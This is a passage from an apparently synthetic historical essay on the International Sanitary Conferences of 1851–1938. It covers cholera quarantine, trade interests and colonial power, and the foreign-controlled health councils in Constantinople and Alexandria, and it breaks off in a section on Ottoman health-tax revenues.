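# The International Sanitary Conferences and the colonial origins of international health law

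## Cholera, quarantine and the fourteen conferences

The International Sanitary Conferences were fourteen meetings, between 1851 and 1938, at which governments tried to agree on common rules against cholera, plague and yellow fever. Eleven European states and the Ottoman Empire attended the first, in Paris, and more than fifty states attended the thirteenth, in 1926. The first sanitary convention to take general effect dates from 1892, after four decades of drafts and quarrels, and others followed quickly. When governments founded the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, it took over these conventions, and its current rules on the international spread of disease, the International Health Regulations, descend from them.

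### The three diseases

Cholera is a bacterial infection of the gut that spreads mainly through water contaminated with faeces. It causes sudden diarrhoea and cramps, and without treatment the loss of fluid can kill within a day (Huber 2020, *Pandemics and the politics of difference*). Clean water prevents the disease, and replacing the lost fluid saves nearly every patient. Many infected people never fall ill, so a healthy-looking traveller can carry the infection across a border.

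Plague is a disease of rodents. Fleas that have fed on infected rats pass it to humans, who develop fever and painful swellings of the lymph nodes, and without antibiotics a large share die. In a rarer form, plague settles in the lungs and spreads from person to person by coughing. Mosquitoes carry the virus that causes yellow fever. Most patients recover after a few days of fever, but the rest bleed, turn yellow as their livers fail, and often die.

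Nobody at the 1851 conference knew how cholera, plague or yellow fever spread. Researchers identified the plague bacterium in 1894 and proved the mosquito's part in yellow fever in 1900. For most of the period, governments were therefore negotiating precautions and could only guess how they worked. Detaining passengers might catch a cholera patient before he went ashore, but it did not stop rats from leaving along the mooring ropes or mosquitoes that had bred in the ship's water casks from flying ashore.

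### Quarantine before 1851

Quarantine, the precaution known in every port, means holding ships, people or goods apart for a fixed time in case they carry disease. Mediterranean ports had developed it against plague. Venice opened the first lazaretto, or quarantine station, in 1423, and other harbour cities copied it.

Rangel de Almeida (2012), in *The 1851 International Sanitary Conference and the Construction of an International Sphere*, describes the quarantine routine that travellers met in the early nineteenth century. Health officers rowed out to an arriving ship and asked for its bill of health, a certificate about conditions at the port it had left. A clean bill meant no disease there, a foul bill meant an outbreak, and a suspect bill lay somewhere between. The officers could then grant free pratique (permission to land at once), anchor the ship apart and watch it with guards on board,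 or send ship, cargo and passengers to the lazaretto for full quarantine and "purification". They took these rules seriously. When a fowl flew from one detained ship to its neighbour at Livorno in 1817, the officers debated at length before ruling that it had to stay there until the neighbour's quarantine ended.

The equivalent on land was the cordon sanitaire, a guarded line that stopped movement into or out of an infected area. The Habsburg Empire kept a permanent one against plague along its Ottoman frontier from the eighteenth century.

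How long a ship was detained depended on the port as much as on the danger. Ségur Dupeyron, a French health official who toured the lazarettos for his government, published the terms in 1834. A ship from Constantinople waited 60 days at a French port and 34 at Venice or Trieste. One from Mexico waited 50 days at Genoa and seven at Marseille. Ports also disinfected letters differently. Marseille dipped them in chlorine, Livorno used vinegar, Genoa passed them through a flame, and Venice and Trieste smoked them with incense and sulphur.

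Ships in quarantine earned nothing while they lay at anchor, and their owners owed sanitary fees. Workers aired "susceptible" goods such as cotton and silk in the open for days, where damp and salt spoiled the more delicate cloth. Captains often could not tell in advance how long they would wait, which made planning difficult. Rangel de Almeida reports that, in a sample of twelve voyages, sailing round the Cape of Good Hope between England and Bombay took 113 days on average, while the route by the Red Sea, Egypt and Marseille took about 55. But on Dupeyron's figures, ships from Egypt faced 47 days of quarantine at Marseille, so a cargo held for the full term lost most of the time saved by the shorter route.

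Some merchants supported quarantine. Local merchants ran the health board at Marseille, which was among the strictest in the Mediterranean. Rangel de Almeida suggests that they preferred a barrier under their own control to one run by doctors or ministers. Port authorities that decided how long each ship waited also decided whose goods reached the market first.

Governments needed diplomacy to relax quarantine, even though each could in principle shorten its own, because each port's treatment of a ship depended on how strict the ship's last port had been. In 1838 the British navy asked Malta, a British colony, to shorten the detention of warships. The governor agreed with the complaint but refused the request, because other ports would then have stopped admitting ships from Malta freely. Trieste had earlier let an ambassador from Constantinople land early, and Toulon and Marseille promptly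 put arrivals from Trieste into quarantine.

According to *The Rise and Progress of International Hygiene*, Adrien Proust, a French physician who later became a leading delegate, held that governments had never acted together on quarantine before 1851. He was right that there had been no general formal agreement between governments, but port authorities had long policed one another, with the strictest setting the standard.

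France proposed a conference in 1838 to agree on common terms. Its foreign minister, Count Molé, wanted to invite only "Mediterranean Christian states", which excluded North Africa. Rangel de Almeida thinks the region's small share of trade mattered more to this exclusion than its religion. The plan lapsed within about a year, probably because France and Britain fell out over Egypt. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, then president of France, revived it in November 1850. Merchants were still pressing governments for relief, as Fidler notes in *The globalization of public health*, but by then governments also had reason to meet because national quarantines had repeatedly and visibly failed to keep out cholera.

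### The spread of cholera from 1817

Cholera had long been endemic in India. In 1817 it began to spread more widely, and historians divide the outbreaks since then into seven pandemics, though they still dispute the exact dates and paths. By Huber's chronology, the first lasted until 1824. According to *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* (Prabhu, 2021), it reached Burma and Ceylon in 1820, killed 100,000 people in Indonesia, and had spread to the Persian Gulf, Syria and southern Russia by 1821. The pandemic then subsided, and western Europeans continued to think of cholera as a disease of the East.

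The second cholera pandemic (1826–37) reached Moscow in 1830, crossed northern Europe to Britain the next year, killed about 21,000 people in Paris in 1832 and went on to North America. The third (1846–60) took a similar path through Russia to Britain, France and the United States, and was still under way when the delegates met in 1851.

The fourth cholera pandemic (1863–75) reached Europe by a new route. In 1865 cholera broke out among pilgrims on the Hajj, the yearly Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Survivors travelled by ship to Suez and by rail to Alexandria, and steamers carried the disease from there to the ports of southern Europe. The fifth pandemic (1881–96) struck Europe, Asia and South America, with a severe outbreak in Hamburg in 1892. In Europe, the sixth (1899–1923) hit Russia hardest and largely spared the west. The seventh began in Indonesia in 1961 and has not ended.

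Faster transport increased the risk of cholera spreading because symptoms appear within about five days of infection. On a sailing ship that took three or four months from India, an outbreak would usually end before the ship arrived. A steamer could arrive while people were still falling ill, and railways could then carry infected passengers across a continent before anyone noticed. A report to the 1866 conference warned that cholera now spread "with all the rapidity of steamships and railway".

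Before the Suez Canal opened in 1869, passengers and goods on the short route from Asia to Europe had to leave one ship at Suez, cross Egypt by land and board another. Afterwards, a single ship could sail from Bombay to Marseille with the same crew, passengers and drinking water. The canal also drew much of the traffic between the two continents into one narrow channel on Egyptian soil. This made it the best place for a checkpoint to stop cholera before it reached the Mediterranean. Britain had the most to lose from a checkpoint there because its ships used the canal most.

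### Contagionists and anticontagionists

Doctors disagreed over whether any checkpoint could work. Contagionists held that cholera passed from person to person or through objects such as clothing and cargo, which would justify isolating travellers for as long as the disease might take to appear. Anticontagionists held that it arose from local conditions such as foul air, filth or a certain kind of soil. On that view, quarantine was useless and crowding people into a dirty lazaretto might even make them ill, while drains and clean streets would help. Few doctors stood at either extreme, and both camps were partly right, since cholera does travel with people and does need bad sanitation to spread. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the bacterium during expeditions to Egypt and India in 1883 and 1884, and much of the profession came to accept a bacterial cause in the following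 years. British governments long favoured the anticontagionist view, which suited British shipping.

### The capitulations

Much of the argument concerned what could be done on Ottoman territory. Europeans already held legal and commercial privileges there under the capitulations, treaties the earliest of which were centuries old. A French or British merchant in Constantinople or Alexandria answered largely to his own consul's court and was exempt from many local taxes. The sultan's officials therefore could not readily fine him for breaking quarantine, or detain his ship, without his government's consent. The European powers gave that consent in exchange for a say in how quarantine was run. Huber describes the conferences' proposals for the region as an extension of the capitulations, with Ottoman and Egyptian money paying for much of the work.

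### The fourteen meetings

| No. | Year | City | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1851–52 | Paris | Conflicting quarantine rules in Mediterranean ports | Draft convention and regulations; few states ratified |
| 2 | 1859 | Paris | Failure of the 1851 drafts | Amended draft; never took effect |
| 3 | 1866 | Constantinople | Cholera carried from Mecca to Egypt and Europe in 1865 | Broad agreement that people carry cholera; no treaty |
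| 4 | 1874 | Vienna | Dispute over quarantine or medical inspection | Ports left free to choose; no treaty |
| 5 | 1881 | Washington | Yellow fever in the United States, and a US demand for checks at foreign ports | No treaty |
| 6 | 1885 | Rome | Cholera in Egypt (1883), then in southern Europe | Adjourned without agreement |
| 7 | 1892 | Venice | Dispute over British ships in the Suez Canal | First convention to take effect, on canal traffic |
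| 8 | 1893 | Dresden | Cholera in Europe in 1892 | Convention on reporting outbreaks and limiting restrictions |
| 9 | 1894 | Paris | Cholera at Mecca in 1893 | Convention on the pilgrimage and the Persian Gulf |
| 10 | 1897 | Venice | Plague in Bombay from 1896 | Convention on plague |
| 11 | 1903 | Paris | Overlapping conventions | Single convention; plan for a permanent office |
| 12 | 1911–12 | Paris | New knowledge of how the diseases spread | Revised convention |
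| 13 | 1926 | Paris | Epidemics after the First World War | New convention, adding typhus and smallpox |
| 14 | 1938 | Paris | Egypt's demand to run its own quarantine | Foreign-dominated council at Alexandria abolished |

Secondary accounts get a few of these entries wrong. Huber places the 1885 conference in Vienna, but it was held in Rome. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* dates the Constantinople conference to 1867 instead of 1866, and *Early International Health Efforts* counts fourteen nations at the 1851 Paris conference instead of twelve. Accounts of the early results also differ. For 1859, Traces de France's *Les six conferences sanitaires internationales de 1851 a 1885* (2022) records only that the diplomats failed to get the 1851 texts into a form fit for signature. Several delegations did sign an amended draft, but it never came into force.

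Between the eleventh and twelfth meetings, governments set up the permanent office that the 1903 delegates had wanted. The Office International d'Hygiène Publique (OIHP) was founded by a treaty signed in Rome in 1907 and based in Paris. Its task was to distribute information about disease. It had no mandate to fight disease itself, as Borowy (2011) points out in *International health work*.

Borowy also argues that the conferences aimed to protect states from outside danger, without regard to the well-being of individual citizens. Huber argues more specifically that the delegates meant to keep cholera out of Europe while trade and imperial traffic continued, and that they had no plan to eradicate it where it killed the most people. Her account is close to the colonial reading of this history, the thesis that governments built international health law to shield Europe and its trade at the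 expense of colonised and weaker peoples.

Some of those peoples' representatives made this charge themselves. At Venice in 1892, the Egyptian delegate, Boutros Pacha, told the Europeans, "You make of Egypt a sentry to safeguard Europe", and objected that they also expected Egypt to pay for the service. Whether his complaint holds for the regime as a whole depends on whom its rules protected, who paid for them, and who decided on them.

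## How trade interests and medical theory shaped the bargaining, 1851–1892

Governments needed forty-one years of meetings to reach the convention of 1892. Norman Howard-Jones, who wrote a history of the conferences for the WHO in 1975, called ignorance of the causes of disease "an insuperable barrier to international agreement" (quoted in Rangel de Almeida).

The sequence of events fits that explanation poorly. In 1866 the delegates largely agreed on how cholera travelled but produced no treaty. They failed again in 1885, after Koch had identified the bacterium. They succeeded in 1892, even though Britain, as Huber notes, held to its anticontagionist position into the 1890s. Medical doubt made the early meetings longer and more confused, but it was harder to settle whose ships would wait and on whose territory.

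### The drafts of 1851

Twelve states each sent one doctor and one diplomat to Paris. The delegates decided to vote as individuals instead of by country, so two men from the same government could cancel out each other's votes. The French pair disagreed over cholera. According to Hillemand and Ségal's *Les six Conférences sanitaires internationales de 1851 à 1885* (2012), the doctor, Mêlier, wanted to leave it off the list of diseases subject to quarantine because no precaution seemed to stop it. The conference agreed with him at first. Then David, the diplomat and the conference's chairman, persuaded the delegates to include cholera quarantine in the text, letting ports hold ships for observation when cholera had definitely broken out.

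After 48 sessions, all held in French, the conference had produced a draft convention of 11 articles and a draft regulation of 137. These limited quarantine to plague, yellow fever and cholera, and tied its length to each disease's incubation period. Once European governments had posted more doctors in the Ottoman Empire, ships arriving from there with a clean bill of health could land immediately.

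The delegates went home pleased. Louis-Napoléon decorated all of them. They collected money for the poorest child born in the district on the last day of the conference, a coachman's son who was to receive it at eighteen.

The trouble began when their governments read the drafts. France insisted that states accept both documents together and without changes, on the ground that government delegates had already settled the text. Britain replied that it had sent its delegates to discuss improvements and had never authorised them to make a treaty. The Foreign Office also pointed out that France had itself added an article after the conference closed. Rangel de Almeida found the other governments' complaints in the British archives:

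| State | Main objections to the 1851 drafts |
|---|---|
| Britain | Longer waits at Malta, unknown new fees, inspection of every ship before departure |
| Spain | Quarantine too short for yellow fever (seven days at most) and too weak for cholera |
| Austria | Seventeen points, including a wish to keep its own rules for Ottoman arrivals and to exempt its recognised steamers as if they were warships |
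| Russia | Wanted a five-year voluntary trial and freedom to depart from the rules in an epidemic |
| Two Sicilies | Did not want to build the quarantine station required of it |
| Tuscany | Inconvenience and harm to trade |
| Ottoman Empire | Would wait for the great powers, and objected to the listing of Egypt as a separate state |

Britain found the drafts too strict and Spain found them too lax. Even if France had allowed amendments, it is hard to see which ones would have satisfied both.

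British departments also disagreed among themselves. Since 1845 Britain had let ships from the Ottoman Empire land at once if they carried a clean bill of health. Under the new regulation it would have had to quarantine them again until the network of European doctors was complete. Malta held ships from Turkey for 24 hours and ships from Egypt for three days, while the new minimum was eight to ten days, counting the voyage. Malta's governor feared that captains would sail on to more distant ports such as Trieste, using up the required days at sea.

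The General Board of Health, guided by the sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick, was the British body most hostile to quarantine, yet it recommended signing the treaty. The Board of Trade at first agreed, but in January 1853 it condemned the drafts for measures "so pregnant with palpable evil" that staying out would do less harm. The Foreign Office would sign only with changes that France refused to grant. The departments responsible for commerce, customs and colonies had turned the government against the treaty.

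### How many states ratified

Historians differ on the number of ratifications. Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar report in *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)* that five countries had ratified within four months. Rangel de Almeida counts four (France, Portugal, Sardinia and Turkey), though he says in one place that they ratified and in another that they signed. Hillemand and Ségal count only France, Portugal and Sardinia.

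The treaty of May 1853 joined only three states, France, Portugal and Sardinia. Some accounts also count Turkey, but James Cabell, an American doctor writing in 1882, says in *A Brief Historical Notice of the Origin and Progress of International Hygiene* that the Turkish representative signed the convention but his government did not ratify it. The claim that five states ratified within four months also conflicts with a British dispatch of July 1852, which names only Portugal and Sardinia as having ratified. The sultan did approve a new Ottoman quarantine regulation in December 1852, as Ersoy and colleagues show, and some later writers may have mistaken it for a ratification.

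Portugal and Italy, which had absorbed Sardinia, withdrew from the treaty in 1865. That left France as the only party.

### Agreement about cholera without a treaty, 1859–1874

Governments sent only diplomats to the second conference, in 1859, so disagreements among doctors cannot explain its failure. Hillemand and Ségal identify the 137-article regulation as the main obstacle of 1851, because it interfered with the way each country ran its ports. The diplomats planned to drop it, put its essential points into the convention and leave each state more freedom. France and Sardinia then went to war with Austria in Italy, and the agreement came to nothing.

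After the epidemic of 1865, France called the third conference, and doctors again took part. It met in Constantinople for 44 sessions between February and September 1866. Most of the city's doctors had been anticontagionists until the events of 1865 changed their minds. The delegates concluded that people carried cholera, that the disease never moved faster than they did, and that nobody had shown it could travel far through the air alone. They suspected an unknown germ in patients' excrement and recognised the danger of sewers and contaminated water. But they made a large mistake in believing that the germ entered the body mainly through breathing.

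France, whose leading doctor at the conference was Antoine Fauvel, wanted to stop cholera before it reached the Mediterranean. The delegates adopted the principle that precautions would be less burdensome and more effective the closer they were to the origin of the disease. This would ease the burden on Marseille but move the work and delays to India, the Red Sea and Egypt. The plan included an international sanitary station at the entrance to the Red Sea. If cholera appeared in the Hejaz, the region around Mecca, all shipping between there and Egypt was to stop.

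The plan also called for sanitary police at places of pilgrimage in India and for the exclusion of pilgrims who could not show that they could support themselves. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain had promised not to interfere with religion, and restricting pilgrimages on the advice of a European conference would have risked breaking that promise. Accepting India as the permanent source of cholera would also have made Britain answerable for every outbreak that travelled west. According to Huber, later measures were concentrated on Ottoman territory partly because Britain had blocked meaningful intervention in India. The Ottoman government was less able to refuse.

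The fourth conference met in Vienna in 1874. Russia had suffered a cholera outbreak in 1869 and wanted standard quarantine rules. Austria-Hungary hoped to found a permanent international commission to study epidemics. France, through Fauvel, defended what he considered rational quarantine. Britain preferred medical inspection, in which a doctor boarded an arriving ship, sent the sick to hospital and let everyone else go. This kept ships moving but depended on good local health officers, which many Mediterranean ports lacked.

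In 1874 the delegates confirmed the medical conclusions of 1866, again accepting that travellers spread cholera and rejecting the view that it was not contagious. But the conference led to neither a convention nor a commission, and governments still could not agree on whether to quarantine healthy passengers from an infected port.

### Who sat and who spoke

Nearly all the delegates were Europeans. In 1851 the Ottoman Empire had two of the 24 seats. Many delegates held that cholera entered Europe through Ottoman territory and that the Ottoman authorities should do more to prevent it. The Ottoman medical delegate, Dr Bartoletti, answered that cholera had reached Turkey in 1830, before the empire had any defences, and that the empire had set up quarantine in 1838. He argued that pilgrims from British India had brought the disease to Mecca by way of the Red Sea and infected Ottoman pilgrims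 there.

Bartoletti was the only Ottoman on the seven-man committee that the conference appointed to draw up reforms for the Ottoman health service. The committee wanted foreign delegates to hold as many votes as Ottoman officials on the health council in Constantinople. But the majority of the conference's delegates voted against giving foreign consuls even an advisory place on local health boards in Europe.

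The chief physician Salih Efendi, an Ottoman, chaired the 1866 conference, and Bartoletti was to be his deputy. Egypt sent Salem Bey, and Persia sent Mirza Malkom Khan, a diplomat and writer who later became a well-known constitutional reformer. Malkom Khan answered the Europeans' condescension with irony. He told them not to be surprised if he had trouble following their statements, since "I come from the centre of Asia". He said he hoped his origin would earn their leniency, which would "only heighten your superiority".

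The Persian delegates also made a medical case. They accepted that cholera had come from India and asked for clothing to be disinfected and for quarantines that matched the disease's incubation period. This was close to the French position, but Persia had its own reasons for taking it, since its Persian Gulf coast was open to ships from Bombay.

The Ottomans also made demands of their own. In 1885 they called for health checks in Ottoman ports on ships arriving from Europe, where cholera had just broken out. The request was fair by the conferences' own reasoning, but European delegates had little interest in measures that would slow their outbound ships. Some of the Ottomans' anger came out only in private. After the 1894 conference, an Ottoman delegate who had said nothing throughout told his British counterpart that he had been "boiling internally" at how the conference legislated on Turkey's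 internal affairs.

The delegates discussed India more than any other country, but no Indian represented it. In 1866 Edward Goodeve, a British surgeon from the Bengal medical service, supplied the expertise on India. When India received separate representation at Rome in 1885, its delegates were British medical men, including Joseph Fayrer, a former surgeon in Calcutta who advised the government on Indian health. This gave Britain more voices at the conference. Algerians and Cubans had no seats of their own because France and Spain represented their colonies. The pilgrims whose movements the delegates proposed to restrict had no representatives either. European merchants and shipowners also had none, but they could lobby their governments at home, as they had been doing since before 1851.

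### The United States asks for checks abroad, 1881

Yellow fever prompted the fifth conference, held in Washington in 1881, where European powers faced the kind of demands they had been making of the Ottomans. After a terrible epidemic in the Mississippi valley in 1878, the United States wanted reliable information on the health of foreign ports and the ships leaving them, and authority for its own consuls to certify those ships before departure.

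Cabell, who later defended the American delegation's conduct, describes its limited powers. Doctors in the American Public Health Association had asked for uniform international quarantine rules. The National Board of Health, a federal body created in 1879, concluded that the United States could not sign a treaty establishing such rules. The federal government could keep an infected ship out, but it had never claimed the right to admit a ship against the wishes of the local health authorities. Congress therefore called a conference only on a notification system, under which states would have to tell each other about disease on their territory.

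The American delegates had to speak and vote against other countries' proposals for international sanitary commissions because Congress had not authorised anything so broad. Cabell admits that they opposed measures they "approved in the abstract".

Many of the other governments disliked the American plan for inspection. They thought port authorities should examine ships and issue bills of health, and they did not want American officials doing so in Liverpool or Havana. Their defence of sovereignty was reasonable, but the European states among them had been unwilling to accept the same defence from the Ottoman government.

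Cuba, then a Spanish colony, was in a position closer to Egypt's. The conference treated it as the main source of yellow fever and recommended clean drinking water, sewers and paved streets there. Until this work was finished, the American commission saw no protection except barring infected ships during the dangerous season. Carlos Finlay, a Havana doctor in the Spanish delegation, suggested that some independent agent must carry yellow fever from the sick to the healthy, and later that year he correctly identified the agent as a mosquito.

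The meeting produced no treaty, but it helps in judging the colonial reading because the state asking for inspections on foreign soil was a former colony, and several of the states that resisted were empires. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic wanted inspections to happen in other countries, but some were better able than others to refuse when asked to accept them at home.

### Britain, Koch and the failure at Rome in 1885

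By the sixth conference, British ships made up about four-fifths of the Suez Canal's traffic by tonnage. British troops had occupied Egypt in 1882, and when cholera broke out there the following year, French critics accused Britain of letting it in from India. The British government sent William Guyer Hunter, a retired surgeon from the Indian service, to investigate. He reported that the disease had arisen in Egypt itself.

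Koch's work threatened that defence. He found the same comma-shaped bacterium in cholera patients in Egypt and Calcutta, and in a Calcutta water tank used by people who had fallen ill. If the bacterium caused cholera, an infected passenger could carry it by ship from Bombay to Suez, and local dirt could not produce the disease without it.

Britain sent its own researchers, Emanuel Klein and Heneage Gibbes, to India in 1884. They also found the bacterium in patients but denied that it was the cause, pointing to people who drank from a contaminated tank and stayed well. The India Office, the department in London responsible for India, convened a committee of physicians that endorsed their conclusion. A British scientific journal printed the committee's findings in 1886 as an "official refutation" of Koch.

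Koch attended the Rome conference for Germany, but the British delegates kept theoretical discussion of cholera's cause off the agenda. The main dispute was over the canal. Continental governments wanted health officers to examine ships from the East at Suez, with a sanitary tax on passing vessels to pay for the service. Britain refused the tax and argued that a ship sailing straight from India to a British port was no danger to the Mediterranean and should pass without hindrance.

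France had practical reasons to press for controls. Cholera had entered through Toulon and Marseille in 1884, and an international system at Suez would also have limited British power in Egypt. Italy, the host, had just lost thousands to the disease in Naples. Germany was less exposed to Mediterranean shipping, and Huber describes its relations with France at the conference as openly strained after the war of 1870–71. But France and Germany worked together to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more".

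Britain withdrew from the discussions. The other states could in theory have signed a convention without it, but the agreement would have achieved very little, because most of the ships using the canal were British and a British army was stationed along it. The conference adjourned and never reconvened.

### Did interest dictate the science?

Some historians have concluded that British governments used science to avoid applying quarantine and so protect trade. Rangel de Almeida cites J. C. McDonald, who made this argument in 1951. In 1948, Erwin Ackerknecht had drawn a broader connection between people's political ideology and the precautions they supported. Peter Baldwin, comparing European countries in 1999, thought that geography explained more than ideology did. A country's position on the routes cholera travelled affected how much it had to gain from stopping ships.

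The British response to Koch is the best evidence for McDonald's view. The India Office had an interest in rejecting a theory that could have disrupted India's trade, and the government published a conclusion that served that interest. Governments also influenced medical opinion at the conferences through their choice of delegates. Rangel de Almeida shows that in 1851 states picked doctors whose views matched their aims. Britain seems to have done the same when it appointed Hunter as a delegate to Rome after he had cleared India of blame for the Egyptian epidemic.

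Huber goes too far in writing that Britain prevented all bacteriological research in India. Koch completed his most important work in Calcutta with the cooperation of British officials, and Klein and Gibbes did bacteriological research there for the government.

There were also honest reasons to doubt Koch in 1884. He had not managed to give cholera to animals, which was one of his own tests for proving that a microbe causes a disease. The bacterium also turned up in healthy people, which looked like a serious objection before doctors understood symptomless infection. Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich hygienist who had no shipping interests to protect, believed that the germ was harmless without the right soil conditions. He believed this strongly enough to test it by drinking a culture of the germ in October 1892, and he had only mild diarrhoea.

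British doctors also had practical reasons to distrust quarantine. Large military cordons in Russia and Prussia had failed to stop cholera around 1830, which Cabell says discredited all such measures for a time. Britain had no major cholera epidemic after 1866. It relied on clean water, sewers and the inspection of arriving ships, while Mediterranean countries with strict quarantine suffered badly in the 1880s. But Britain's port system also isolated cholera patients, which implies that its doctors believed the sick could spread the disease. The official British position was therefore less anticontagionist than the quarrel with Koch suggests.

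Commercial interest helps to explain why British officials held on to these doubts for so long, and why they applied a higher standard of proof to a theory that threatened the canal traffic. The doubts themselves had other origins. The case of 1852 is the most revealing, because medical doctrine and commercial interest favoured different policies and the government followed the commercial interest.

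### What made the bargain of 1892 possible

The seventh conference, held in Venice in January 1892, succeeded largely because its scope was narrow. The delegates of 1851 had tried to write rules for three diseases and every Mediterranean port, while those at Venice dealt only with cholera, and chiefly with ships passing through the Suez Canal. They did not have to agree on quarantine at home, where governments were most protective of their own administrations.

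Britain and Austria-Hungary had also agreed on the outline of a deal in 1891, so Britain came to Venice with a proposal it could accept instead of facing a continental plan it had to resist. The deal let British ships keep moving through the canal, including some from infected ports, provided nobody on board had contact with the shore. In exchange, Britain accepted disinfection of suspect ships, guards to enforce their isolation, and a more international health council in Alexandria with fewer local members. These concessions gave France a check on British control of Egypt's quarantine.

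Technical improvements made this exchange practical. In 1851 a port could do little with a suspect ship except hold it or let it in. Later, a steamer with its own doctor and disinfecting stove could carry out quarantine measures during the voyage, and the next port could receive a warning by telegraph before the ship arrived.

The choice of delegates probably helped too. *Die internationale Sanitäts-Conferenz in Venedig*, a German-language report on the conference, lists members of the Alexandria health council in the British, Greek and Italian delegations. These men knew how the checks worked in practice. None of this required Britain to admit that Koch had been right.

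The UK Parliament's treaty record, *International Sanitary Convention (1892)*, shows that governments then moved quickly. Ten states signed on 30 January. Britain did not sign until 6 July, but it ratified along with eleven other parties between 30 July and 9 August. Cholera was already spreading through Russia that summer and may have hurried them. The Hamburg epidemic cannot have done so, because it began in mid-August, after they had ratified.

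The Ottoman Empire ratified in February 1893, with a reservation. Egypt was not one of the fourteen parties, although the canal crossed its territory and it had to carry out most of the checks.

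## Foreign-controlled health councils in Constantinople, Alexandria and Tehran

The health council at Alexandria was responsible for carrying out the 1892 convention in Egypt. It had foreign members and ran the country's maritime quarantine. Constantinople also had a health council, and Tehran and Tangier had smaller ones. Through these councils, European governments helped decide whom other states quarantined on their own soil, for how long and at whose expense.

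Foreign control was much stronger in Alexandria than in Constantinople. In Constantinople, the Ottoman government ran its own stations and nearly always supplied the council's chairman. But the foreign delegates could block rules that would have slowed their countries' ships, and they had some control over the money.

### How Constantinople got its council

In the 1830s Sultan Mahmud II wanted a quarantine service like those in Europe. Bulmuş (2012), in *Plague, Quarantines and Geopolitics in the Ottoman Empire*, describes a proposal by Hamdan bin Osman, an Algerian writer whom the French had expelled for protesting against their conquest of his country. Hamdan was willing to borrow French methods and experts, but he wanted the sultan to appoint a Muslim supervisor with full authority, who would convene a council daily to examine new arrivals' papers and decide how long to quarantine them.

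The British ambassador, Lord Ponsonby, objected to the quarantine in March 1838 because he expected it to cost European merchants money and doubted that it would rid the city of plague. That August, Britain and the empire concluded a trade treaty that cut tariffs for British merchants. Bulmuş reports that during the negotiations Britain insisted on a council with European members to supervise the quarantine, and that Mahmud gave way.

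Hamed Troyansky (2021) finds that by the 1840s quarantine reform in the eastern Mediterranean conflicted with British, French and Austrian trade, while Russia argued for strict quarantine in the Middle East and gathered scientific data to support its case. This division among the powers later gave the Ottomans allies on the council.

On 10 January 1840 the Ottoman foreign minister, Mustafa Reşid Pasha, formally invited other governments to send delegates, and twelve did so by Ersoy and colleagues' count. Each state could appoint one delegate, and in return its ships would pay a health tax. The capitulations made it hard for the Ottoman government to tax or detain European ships without such an agreement. The government also lacked trained quarantine staff and was already recruiting doctors abroad. The Ottomans therefore chose to invite the delegates, but they did so under pressure and with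 few alternatives.

Historians date the council to 1838 or 1839, and it first met on 27 May 1840. Ersoy and colleagues say it had 21 members, 13 of them foreign, although elsewhere they list delegates from only nine European states. The eight Ottoman members were the vice-president, an interpreter, two Muslim officers and four doctors with European degrees.

### Who had the majority

The Ottoman members were formally in a minority, yet European delegates complained for decades that the Ottomans dominated the council. Concepcion (2023), who used British Foreign Office papers, describes a quarrel in June 1869, when the council had nine Ottoman and eleven foreign delegates. During a debate on health taxes, the Prussian delegate said that Ottoman votes should carry no more weight than foreign ones. The Ottoman members were so angry that the council suspended the discussion and referred the matter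 to the government. The British delegate, Dr Dickson, hoped that the incident would end Ottoman "preponderance" and wanted to limit the government to a third of the votes.

In 1897 the French delegate Proust explained how the Ottoman government could win votes on the council with only eight of the 21 voting members. Another four to six members represented foreign states but were non-Muslim Ottoman subjects. Proust said they voted with the government's delegates, which would give it at least 12 votes. He proposed cutting the government's members to four and making the United States, Persia, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, and Sweden and Norway send their own citizens. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted European consulates to dominate the council. The foreign delegates also disagreed among themselves, and French critics resented German, Austrian and Russian support for Ottoman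 quarantine.

The Ottoman government avoided Proust's reorganisation. Bulmuş concludes that the government dominated the council from the 1840s, and the daily administration provides good evidence for this. The secretary kept the minutes in Ottoman Turkish with a short French summary, and Ottoman subjects held the leading posts in the quarantine service. But the events of 1865 show that the government could not always get the council to adopt the rules it wanted.

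### What the council could order

The council set the length of quarantine, decided which ports counted as infected, and sent doctors to investigate outbreaks. Officials could carry out its decisions only after the government approved them. After plague broke out at Benghazi in 1858, Dr Bartoletti, the empire's delegate at the conferences, complained that foreign consuls had interfered with his measures there. The council ruled that it alone had authority over public health in the provinces and that consuls had no right to intervene. An Ottoman official had used an international body to keep individual foreign governments out.

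When cholera spread from Egypt in the summer of 1865, the grand vizier, Fuad Pasha, asked the council for stricter measures. It refused, so in July he ordered a ten-day quarantine on his own authority for all ships from infected ports. Delegates from the foreign embassies protested that he had no right to act without the council's approval. When he summoned the council to discuss the epidemic, they complained that calling it to his offices insulted its independence. Fuad answered that the council had members from several countries but remained a "Turkish institution" under his administration.

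Concepcion thinks the delegates probably resisted because of commercial worries, although they presented the matter as a dispute over the council's rights. That seems likely, because a longer wait in the Dardanelles would have cost their countries' merchants money. The delegates also seem to have resisted partly because they did not yet expect a large epidemic, as the few cases in Constantinople were still confined to the naval hospital.

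Later that year, people in Larnaca, Cyprus, rioted because the council's rules allowed only five days' quarantine for passengers from an infected port. They wanted ten, citing an order from Fuad Pasha. The local quarantine doctor gave in on the advice of the town's foreign consuls while he waited for instructions from Constantinople.

The Larnaca riot shows how far the council went beyond the older capitulations, which had covered only Europeans. Foreign delegates on the council voted on how well Ottoman subjects could protect themselves from disease. Ersoy and colleagues, like Huber, see the international health measures as an extension of the capitulations, and a Turkish history of quarantine published in 1938 called quarantine "one of the last capitulations" in its title.

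Outside scrutiny also had a medical justification. Bartoletti told the 1866 conference that Ottoman stations had quarantined more than 25,000 people during the epidemic and recorded only 480 cholera cases. An international inquiry found that some 2,500 people had died in Smyrna, but only nine of them in the city's quarantine station. It traced the epidemic in the town at the Dardanelles to guards and tradesmen who went in and out of the station there. The inquiry suspected that officials had under-reported cases and that the stations had helped to spread cholera. But foreign supervision had not made the quarantine stricter, since the council had rejected Fuad's proposals that summer.

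### Who paid

The health tax agreed in 1840 was 40 piastres per ship, whatever its size. In its first year it raised 5,660 piastres, about what 140 ships would have owed. The service's chief financial official, Baki Efendi, warned in 1842 that this had covered less than a tenth of the costs and that stations might have to close.

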